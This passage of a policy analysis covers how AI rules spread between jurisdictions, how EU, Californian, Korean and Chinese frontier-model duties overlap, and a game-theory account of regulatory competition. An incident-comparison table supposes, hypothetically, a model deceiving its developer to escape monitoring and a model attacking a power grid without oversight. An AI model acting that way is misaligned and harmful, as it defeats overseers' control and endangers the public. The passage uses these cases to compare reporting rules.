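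One-time costs favour the EU version. A study for the European Commission estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year. A company that has already set one up to stay in Europe can use much of it elsewhere.

### The 2022 predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast before ChatGPT was released, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the law. EU officials were more confident. Crum quotes the Council's 2024 announcement that the Act "can set a global standard".

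| Prediction in 2022 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply some high-risk requirements abroad, especially for medical devices and perhaps for software that manages workers | Untested, because the duties have not begun |
| Some developers of general-purpose models will build EU requirements into products sold everywhere | Unclear; several American developers accepted the EU's code, but they already had similar policies |
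| Notices about AI-generated content will have only a weak effect abroad, since companies can easily remove them | Too early to judge; the EU duty began in August 2026 |
| Some governments will adopt EU-inspired rules, most probably for high-risk systems | Partly right: South Korea has similar duties, and Colorado passed some but replaced them |
| China is more likely to copy than the US federal government | Neither has copied the Act |
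| EU rules will have more influence abroad than American or Chinese ones | Mixed; an important norm for frontier developers began in American companies |

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules on AI because it had often borrowed from EU law, including on chemicals, competition and data protection. But they did not expect China to restrict its own government's use of AI, and they thought its early rules on algorithms left less room for European ones. Both doubts look justified, since China kept to its own narrow rules, which target companies rather than state surveillance.

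They also distinguished the US federal government from the states, and thought some states might adopt EU-style rules. Colorado's first AI law fits this prediction, although it did not last.

Patel considers the Brussels effect limited, since no other AI law matches the Act's breadth, strictness and enforcement. In *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026) surveyed the jurisdictions with the most AI laws and also found significant differences. South Korea is the best case for a *de jure* effect. It has adopted the form of many EU duties, but it does not yet apply the same pressure because its government suspended fines at first.

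The EU has also delayed the part of its law that, according to the forecast, was most likely to spread to other countries. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that the postponement took effect six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, wrote that the Act was meant to be a global benchmark. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish think tank PISM, argues that the amendments weaken the EU's position as a standard-setter.

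### Companies that mention the AI Act

The main new evidence for a *de facto* effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. It found that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

This percentage is based on a small number of companies. Only 13% of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, roughly 3% of the whole sample. The foundation itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

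Companies headquartered outside the EU can also be legally required to comply with the Act. Hajdari's article first says that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems, or their outputs, are used in the EU. Many of the 96 companies may therefore be preparing to obey a law that applies to them. Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and American companies 35%, as one would expect if the companies citing the Act were those selling software in Europe.

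Citing the Act also does not show that a company has changed a product. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. The evidence is better for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. A comparable test for AI would check whether a hiring tool sold in Ohio has the same safeguards as the version sold in Germany.

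*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that is optimistic about the Act, concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology rules by redesigning only their European services.

### Copying or a common cause?

Similar rules can appear in two countries because one copied the other, because both copied a third, or because both faced the same problem. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

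A government cannot copy a text that does not exist yet, so timing can rule out copying but cannot prove it. The date of adoption may also be the wrong date to use. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a law can influence other countries while still a draft, as the AI Act did.

Reused text is stronger evidence of copying, provided the wording is distinctive. A long identical sentence or the same odd definition is hard to explain without a common source, whereas two laws that both mention "high-risk AI systems" may share only the field's vocabulary.

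Governments also sometimes name their sources. New Zealand's AI Forum wrote that its principles drew on the European Commission's ethics guidelines. In Brazil, the lower-house member responsible for an AI bill called the EU's efforts the main inspiration, yet the bill relied much more on existing sectoral regulators than the EU proposal did. Such statements show that lawmakers read a foreign text, but not how much of it they used. Lawmakers may also cite a respected foreign law to defend a policy they already wanted.

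About a dozen jurisdictions responded within a month to the Grok scandal of January 2026. Users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X, had been making sexualised images of real people, including children. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, while Britain and the EU took more gradual steps. Indian officials ordered X to remove illegal images, French prosecutors widened an existing investigation and California's attorney general opened a new one.

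These governments acted too soon to have modelled new laws on each other's, and they mostly used powers they already had. Their reasons also differed. According to Digital Watch, Malaysia and Indonesia cited obscene images and the Philippines cited child protection, while the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. All of them were responding to the same scandal. The Philippines may have imitated its neighbours, since it blocked Grok soon after they did, but the three governments may also have had similar concerns and acted separately.

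X's reaction shows a limit of the *de facto* Brussels effect. The company announced it would block sexualised images of real people where such content was illegal. Because it could easily separate users by country, strict rules in one place did not automatically protect people elsewhere.

A similar burst of activity followed Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, according to the newsletter techieray, the European Commission relied on existing cybersecurity duties, British financial authorities issued a joint statement, Japan convened a financial task force and South Korea set up a security committee. These actions have little in common except the event that prompted them, so a count of them would wrongly suggest rapid diffusion.

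### Reused wording in American bills

Researchers have studied text reuse most closely in the United States, where many legislatures write in the same language. The American Civil Liberties Union and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, used computational methods to analyse 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) report that the bills date from 2023 to April 2025 and that those which seem to be moving in parallel often borrow and refine one another's language.

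Bills in two states can also share text because both adapted the same model bill, even if neither state influenced the other. CNTR at Brown University's *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025) lists three model bills, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (a conservative network of state legislators), the Lawyers' Committee (a civil rights group) and the software company Workday.

For example, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows matching passages in a template from the education initiative TeachAI and in guidance from West Virginia and Utah. The paper measures this overlap by counting the distinct phrases of five, eight and ten words that each pair of documents shares. Two authors could easily both write "the use of artificial intelligence", which is five words, but they are much less likely to write the same ten words by chance.

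The study also uses a language model to find sentences that have nearly the same meaning. Its similarity-score thresholds are 0.80 for close paraphrases, 0.90 for near-duplicates and 0.98 for practically identical sentences. Together, the two measures can detect passages that a state copied and then edited. The measures only identify which documents are connected, so researchers have to use dates and drafting histories to establish who copied whom.

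Comparing the wording of policies is also different from comparing their aims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores the meaning of AI policy documents on 31 variables. This method could rate two bills as similar in purpose even if they had no sentence in common. It could also show that a narrow bill and a strict one impose entirely different duties despite sharing definitions, which a comparison of wording would miss.

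Most of this borrowed language never becomes law. FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that states enacted only about 9% of the AI bills it tracked. Most of these dealt with the government's own use of AI or with investment, and did not impose direct duties on industry. Counts of similar bills therefore exaggerate how far strict rules have spread.

### A safety framework from company policy to state law

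A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer says which severe dangers it tests for, what results would worry it and how it would respond. Anthropic published an early version, its "responsible scaling policy", in September 2023. The company defined levels of danger and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and included this kind of scaling policy among the practices it recommended. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own frameworks.

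At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced AI models. The EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York later adopted the idea, but they changed the commitment to hold back models whose risks can't be reduced enough.

| Text | Name of the document | When the developer must hold back | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Responsible scaling policy | When safety measures fall behind the model's abilities | None in law |
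| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety framework | When it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | None in law |
| New York's bill as passed, June 2025 | Safety and security protocol | When release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Safety and Security Framework | When it cannot judge the risks acceptable | Fines for breaching the AI Act's underlying duties |
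| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Frontier AI framework | No general rule, but it must follow its own framework | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Frontier AI framework | No general rule, as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The Seoul text required companies to set thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable" and, in the extreme case, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could fine it for ignoring them.

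The EU code includes a version of this promise. A company that signs it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, under criteria that it writes and justifies itself. It must cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Office sees the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the code to keep access to the European market.

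SB 53 turns the promise into a transparency requirement. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its thresholds, its safety measures and how it uses them to decide whether to release a model. The law doesn't define when a risk is too high. California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise to stop is enforceable if the framework includes one. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

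New York is the clearest example of a strict rule being dropped when one state copied another's AI law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That language, and the term "safety and security protocol", also appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the bill's text with wording from SB 53, a later California law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

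The evidence of copying is good at most of these steps. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, and Hochul described New York's law as building on California's. The timing is consistent with copying, and the two laws share distinctive wording. The evidence linking the EU code to SB 53 is weaker, because they appeared within three months of each other and could both have drawn on the Seoul commitments and the companies' existing documents. In any case, American companies wrote this norm first, and European officials and outside experts adapted it.

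The framework had no record of preventing a catastrophe when these governments chose it. It was easy to require because companies already knew how to write such a document and had agreed to publish it. That may also explain why the American laws are mild, since a rule based on what the leading companies do will seldom require them to do much more.

### The British institute abroad

The British institute became a model for other countries within months of its launch. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea may have been copied from it, because they came later and had similar names and tasks. The American institute was probably not a copy, since it appeared at almost the same time as the British one.

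Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. They take the number from a British government announcement from the Seoul summit about a network of institutes. The number is therefore a better count of governments that promised to cooperate than of institutes; Germany, for example, signed up without having one.

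The governments that did follow often adapted the model to the institutions they already had. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, and France linked several public bodies instead of founding a large new one. The British institute's name is easier to copy than its setup, because it started with its own budget and hired heavily from outside government.

Software is the clearest sign of direct British influence. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Staff who use the same program can repeat each other's tests, and they pick up some of the British institute's habits. A shared program is stronger evidence of influence than a shared name because its source can be traced.

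The institutes' names have continued to change in similar ways. Germany chose "security" for its planned institute after Britain switched to the same word. Germany may have followed Britain, but its decision also came after a year of growing concern about AI and cyberattacks.

### What each kind of pressure can carry

The United States could get other countries to accept strict nuclear inspections because it could refuse to deliver fuel and reactors. Countries rarely have similar leverage to spread their AI rules.

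The nearest equivalent is what Siegmann and Anderljung call conditionality, in which the EU offers something to governments that adopt similar rules. The GDPR works partly in this way. Companies can transfer personal data more easily to countries whose protections the EU considers adequate, so governments have a reason to legislate. The AI Act puts pressure on companies that sell in Europe, but it offers foreign governments no comparable reward for copying it, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought conditionality implausible for AI.

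Access to the European market can spread requirements that are expensive to confine to one version of a product, such as better training data, testing and risk management. It can also spread documentation, since a company that has written it for European customers can give it to others with little extra work. Market access does little to spread bans, because a company can withhold a prohibited product from Europe and continue to sell it elsewhere. It also has little influence on police forces and other government users, which don't need European customers.

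Countries copy the language of AI rules more reliably than the duties. The EU's idea of "trustworthy AI" influenced principles that 42 countries signed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but even EU members took it up unevenly. Of 17 national strategies they published between the EU's ethics guidelines in 2019 and its policy paper in early 2020, five mentioned trustworthy AI explicitly, and only Malta's incorporated all seven of the guidelines' requirements.

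A faithful copy of a law can also have little effect. More than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products. Yet a review found only 798 court claims under the directive in the EU itself between 2000 and 2016, although it probably missed some. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that the directive's spread may have had limited practical effect.

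Professional contact spreads practical knowledge, such as how to run a test, record the settings or check an automatic grader. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* lists international organisations, consultants and civil-society groups among those who pass this knowledge between governments. They can spread a method quickly because adopting it rarely requires legislation, but they cannot pass on legal powers, which do require it. Germany's institute could use Inspect from its first day, but it would need a law to make a company hand over a model for testing.

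## Overlaps, conflicts and gaps between rulebooks

A company that releases a frontier model in several countries mostly has to meet similar requirements several times. These requirements seldom conflict, but each authority requires its own paperwork. An event that the company must report within days in one place may not count as an incident in another.

Complaints about fragmentation can refer to any of these problems:

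- Duplication: two authorities demand the same thing, such as a report on the same accident.
- Conflict: a company cannot obey one rule without breaking another.
- Gap: no rulebook covers a danger, sometimes because each government leaves it to somebody else.

Governments can reduce duplication by accepting each other's forms. A conflict lasts until a government changes its rule or the affected company leaves the market. Closing a gap usually requires a new rule.

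### One model in four markets

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a large language model using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and offers it to the public in the EU, California, South Korea and China. (The case is hypothetical, since the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.)

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that South Korea also chose 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure in President Biden's revoked order. China's generative AI measures contain no such threshold. The model in the example exceeds all three thresholds, but one trained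 with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exceed only the EU's.

The EU's deadlines come mostly from its voluntary code of practice. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

| | EU | California | South Korea | China | Can one document serve several? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup>; for the framework, also revenue above $500 million | At least 10<sup>26</sup>, with further risk criteria in draft rules | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Yes, one estimate of computing power for all but China |
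| Registration | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | None | Local representative for some foreign companies | Algorithm filing and security assessment | No |
| Safety framework | To the AI Office within five business days of completion | On the developer's website | Risk management plan | No equivalent in the generative AI measures | Largely |
| Report on the model | To the AI Office by release | On the website by release | Results of safety measures, to the science ministry | Part of the security assessment | Partly |
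| Incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incident management, in draft rules | Report illegal content; no fixed number of days | Partly |

General cybersecurity laws add deadlines of their own, which the table leaves out.

The EU's deadlines also interact. Under *Article 52* (European Commission), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then gives the developer four weeks from that notice to complete its safety framework, which must also be ready two weeks before release. If the developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and wants to release the model on 1 April, the framework is due on 18 March, two weeks before release, rather than on 29 March, four weeks after the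 notice.

A report filed under the EU code does not count under California's law, or vice versa, but a developer can reuse most of the text. Both require a safety framework. The EU version must estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk, and California's must explain how the developer manages risks from using its models internally. A framework that covered both points would still need two versions, because California lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details from the published text, while the EU's AI Office receives the framework unredacted.

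Reports on the model itself also overlap. California allows its transparency report to be part of a larger document, so the developer could publish a summary of its EU report and add the items California requires, such as the languages the model supports. The same tests could supply the results that South Korea's ministry wants. The tests would be less useful in China, where the rules also cover political content that the other three governments do not ask about.

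South Korea's requirements are the least settled of the four. Baker Botts, another law firm, describes a draft notice on risk assessment, incident management and the submission of results. CoinGeek, a news site, reports that the government's first-year pause on fines also covers investigations.

### Different ideas of an incident

The EU code and California's law differ more in what counts as an incident than in how fast a company must report one. Three hypothetical events show the difference. The first involves a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

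| Event | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | First report within 5 days | No report required |
| Outside any test, the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but causes no harm | No fixed deadline, unless the event also involves a security breach or another listed harm | Report within 15 days |
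| With no human oversight, the model attacks a power grid, causing irreversible disruption and $2 billion in damage; lives are still in danger | First report within 2 days | Within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police; within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

Companies and governments would benefit from having both rulebooks in the first two cases, because each covers something the other misses. The AI Office might also learn of the deception from the developer's updated report on the model. Under the code, a near miss can require the developer to update that report, and the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days.

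The deadlines do not conflict, since a developer that meets the shortest one meets them all. New York will add a 72-hour deadline in January 2027. A report written within a day will be thin, but under the EU code the developer records what it does not know yet, sends updates at least every four weeks, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A single form could cover the first incident report to both the EU and California. The EU code lists seven items, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. California requires four: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU list already includes the first two, so a combined form would need nine fields. The European Commission has had its own template since November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission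 published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

A single law can also create duplicate duties. Freshfields, a law firm, points out that the AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, an accident with a medical tool built on such a model could require two reports. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one Korean system could be both "high-performance" and high-risk, and so face two sets of requirements.

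### Where a company could not obey both

Secrecy law is the most likely source of a true conflict. The EU code lets a developer redact its model report where national security law requires it, but makes no such exception for the safety framework. If the American government classified part of a framework, the developer could not both keep that part secret and send the AI Office the full text. It could withdraw from the code, which is voluntary, but the AI Office would then probably ask for much of the same information under the Act.

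China's Data Security Law of 2021 could cause a more serious conflict. The law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese developer might have to either break Chinese law to answer a European demand for information or refuse and risk a European fine.

A company can deal with most other differences by offering a different version in each market or staying out of a market. Fritz and Giardini, who run Digital Policy Alert, warn that firms may skip entire markets rather than work through each one's requirements. People in those markets then lose access to a product even though no two laws contradict each other.

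### What the rulebooks leave out

A developer could release a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations without reaching the computing thresholds for frontier duties in the EU or California. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need additional legislation.

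A low threshold can cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected its duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, or give companies a quick way to contest their classification. In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, taking thresholds elsewhere into account. The thresholds could therefore move closer together, although nobody has to make them match.

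A company can also use a powerful model for months before releasing it. California requires the largest developers to submit a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU code asks developers to assess risks throughout development, but their main report is due only on release.

Adding more rulebooks is least likely to fill the gap around government use of AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Writing rules in parallel fills a gap when governments leave out different things, but California and the EU have both deliberately left out government use.

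### How much the rulebooks have in common

In 2024 Digital Policy Alert compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and found 74 kinds of requirement, which appeared 744 times in all. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation appeared in every jurisdiction. More than a third of the 74 kinds appeared in just one or two. The seven jurisdictions drew their rules from ten areas of policy, from consumer protection to content moderation, so aligning them would have meant involving several kinds of regulator.

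The project has since compared 84 rulebooks from 19 jurisdictions with nine international frameworks. The rulebooks contain 454 provisions and 935 requirements, which the researchers sorted into 50 types. The researchers choose the categories, and the two comparisons cover different texts, so the drop from 74 types in the earlier comparison to 50 is not evidence that the rules are converging.

Domestic and international texts agree mainly on broad principles. Some domestic duties, including licensing and registration, have no counterpart in the nine frameworks. A licence needs an office that can grant or refuse it, and international bodies have no such office for AI. A company also cannot easily reuse its work on these duties in other markets. In the four-market example, the developer could reuse much of its safety framework, but no document written for the EU or California would replace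 the Chinese filing.

Such counts are better for finding differences than for judging their importance, because a duty to display a notice and a duty to test a model for months each count as one requirement.

### What duplication costs

The best-known figures cover the cost of one law. For example, the study for the European Commission that estimated the cost of a quality management system did not estimate the added cost to a company when several governments want similar systems. Multiplying those figures by the number of jurisdictions would overstate the cost, because a company can reuse much of the work.

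In a hypothetical case, testing a model costs $2 million and adapting the results for each of four governments costs $100,000. The developer pays $2.4 million if all four accept the same tests, but $8.4 million if each requires its own. Accepting the same tests would therefore save far more than agreeing on a common reporting form, which is a practical reason for the institutes' joint testing.

A small company with a simpler product might spend only $200,000 on tests but the same $400,000 on adapting them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed-door discussion of this problem. Some participants argued, without giving figures, that reconciling overlapping duties takes effort away from improving safety practices, and that this falls hardest on smaller organisations and public bodies. The rules for frontier models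 mostly spare small companies, since few can afford to train such a model. The concern applies more to rules on uses such as hiring, where many small firms sell software.

### One international body or a network

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman have both called for a body like the IAEA to regulate the most powerful models. The idea returned in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), the call advocates mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. It also proposes exploring a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

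Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of other international regimes to weigh the trade-offs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body could have more political power than several weak ones, and it would spare governments the expense of attending many forums. But it could also be slow to act and hard to reform, and it would struggle to set rules strict enough to achieve much without putting governments off joining. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that whether centralisation is better depends on the details of the body's design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

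Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge a *regime complex*. Keohane and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that loosely linked institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive regime. Alter and Meunier drew attention to a drawback in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), called forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body they expect to favour them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think even forum shopping can be useful, for example when one forum is stuck.

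Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the present arrangement in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They consider a central body premature and ill-suited to such a fast-changing technology. In their view, having many linked forums means that a failure in one does not stop work in the others, and duplicated efforts act as natural experiments. Their model is the internet, which several organisations run without a central governing body. Komaitis agrees and adds that governments first need technical expertise of their own, because they depend on the companies they regulate for much of their evidence.

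The internet is a weaker precedent for AI governance than it looks. Network owners have an immediate reason to follow the common protocols, because otherwise they cannot exchange data with other networks, but a developer that ignores a safety standard still has a working model. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

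Supporters of a central body can also argue that a network may need many more agreements as it grows. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with roughly the square of the number of its members because every pair can exchange information, but every pair may also need an agreement. The 19 jurisdictions in Digital Policy Alert's comparison form 171 pairs, so they would need up to 171 agreements to recognise each other's tests pair by pair. With a shared testing standard, each jurisdiction would have to sign up only once.

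The best counterargument is that a central body with strong powers is not achievable. Abecassis (2024), in *Global Governance of Digital Economy*, describes AI as an economic competition, a geopolitical confrontation and an ethical debate at the same time, and argues that the links between them prevent a unified regime. The United States and China disagree about the purpose of the rules as well as their wording, and a new organisation would face the same disagreement. Kerry and colleagues similarly think that broad consensus on military AI is impossible unless those two countries agree first.

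Neither side has much evidence from AI itself. The four-market example suggests a compromise in which governments would centralise a few narrow tasks and leave the rest as they are. A common incident form with nine fields would not require China and the EU to agree on free speech, or California and South Korea to agree on penalties. An institution that could block a model's release would need agreement on how dangerous a model must be to justify blocking it, which is much harder.

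### What could join the rulebooks together

California has already written one form of recognition into law, though only for federal rules on incident reporting. It works as follows:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
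3. Meeting that standard then counts as obeying California's rule, and missing it counts as breaking California law.

This removes the duplication while keeping the state's power to punish. California has no equivalent provision for foreign rules, so a report to the EU does not satisfy California's reporting requirement.

Governments would need more preparation before recognising each other's results. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted common definitions, benchmarks and procedures for checking compliance first. They also warned that full harmonisation could settle on the lowest common standard. One participant preferred compatibility, where laws differ but a company can obey all of them. This is realistic for safety frameworks, which are already close to compatible.

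The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in 2024, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*. The treaty requires governments that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. It gives them considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies, and it does not cover national defence. The treaty has no computing threshold or incident form, so it would not reduce the paperwork in the four-market example.

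The UN's scientific panel on AI has even less power over companies. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists the August 2025 resolution that set the panel's terms and the panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. It could still help governments agree on which dangers are real, and it has an audience. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council in September along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

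Companies can also report voluntarily under a common framework backed by the G7. Brookings (2026) found that companies benefited from reporting, but that the framework's flexibility made their answers hard to compare. A regulator would have to tighten the questions before it could use these reports in place of its own, and that might discourage companies from taking part.

Other efforts are political statements. Buza and Yönt Gökcen list one on AI and emerging technologies that the G20's innovation ministers issued in September 2026. Ministers can use such a statement to promise to work towards common rules, but no company has to obey it. The same is true of the Finnish and Norwegian call.

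Britain wants to go further when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The section on incidents is the most likely to save companies work, provided governments agree on definitions and deadlines as well as the principle of disclosure. Even then, the compact would bind companies only where governments put it into their own laws, and Britain has no AI law.

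### Nuclear safety was a patchwork too

Those who began writing common reactor safety guidelines in 1974 had several advantages that AI negotiators lack. The IAEA already existed, so they didn't need to create a forum. The United States was the leading supplier and wanted an agreement. Most countries outside the Soviet bloc had also given up alternatives to American-style light-water reactors, so the guidelines mainly had to cover one family of reactors. According to the NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, this last fact gave officials hope of success.

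Even so, the talks lasted about twenty years and the guidelines stayed optional. Morris Rosen of the IAEA thought their general use "may still be many years in the future". Meanwhile, the agency asked exporting countries to replace their separate aid efforts with a joint programme to strengthen regulators in the countries buying reactors. Even with a leading state and a central agency, there was no common rulebook or shared approach to helping those countries.

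In nuclear safety, paperwork was a smaller obstacle than the lack of agreement on how safe a reactor had to be. AI rulebooks leave the same question open, since the EU code and California's law both let developers set their own thresholds. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could read the same test results in the same format and still have no common standard for deciding whether the model should be on the market.

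## Whether governments compete by loosening or tightening rules

Since the start of 2025, governments have both loosened and tightened AI rules. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, Colorado narrowed its law and Britain put off a bill, while California, New York, China and also the EU added requirements. Fear of losing companies clearly influenced Colorado and probably Britain, but it explains less of the EU's delay. There is hardly any evidence that an AI company has moved because of AI rules.

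### A game with two governments

*Regulatory competition* means governments change their rules to attract or keep companies, investment or influence. Suppose governments A and B each choose strict or lax AI rules. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second, and the payoffs include both safety and investment.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A lax | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

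If government B is strict, government A gets 4 by being strict and 5 by loosening its rules, because companies move to A. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by loosening. A therefore loosens its rules no matter what B does, and B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although both would prefer strict rules everywhere, which would give them 4 each.

Now suppose the strict country's rules apply to any company that sells there. A company that moves to the lax country must still comply to keep its customers in the strict one, so fewer companies move. The payoff for being the only country to loosen its rules falls from 5 to 3.

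| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A lax | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government now does best by matching the other, so two strict governments have no reason to change, and neither do two lax ones. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give A an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and lax rules give it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Strict rules are better only if *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which a believable promise to be strict is enough to get both governments to be strict. A promise does not help in the first game, because each government gains by breaking it.

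The second table leaves out the protection that market access gives a government that stays strict when the other does not. If being strict alone gave A 1.5 instead of 1, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B was strict too for staying strict to be worthwhile. If it gave A more than 2, A would stay strict whatever B did.

Assurance that others will keep strict rules is harder to get when more governments are involved. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but A benefits from strict rules only if every other government is also strict, and each has an independent 90% chance of being so. With six other governments, the chance that all are strict is 53%, which is just enough for A to stay strict. With seven, it is 48%, and A should loosen its rules.

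Even in the first game, repeated play can keep governments from loosening their rules. A government that loosens gains 1 point once, but it loses 2 points in every later round if the other responds by staying lax for good. Loosening then brings no net gain as long as governments value each round at least a third as much as the one before. Ministers who expect to leave office before the other government responds may value later rounds less than that.

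### Evidence from other industries

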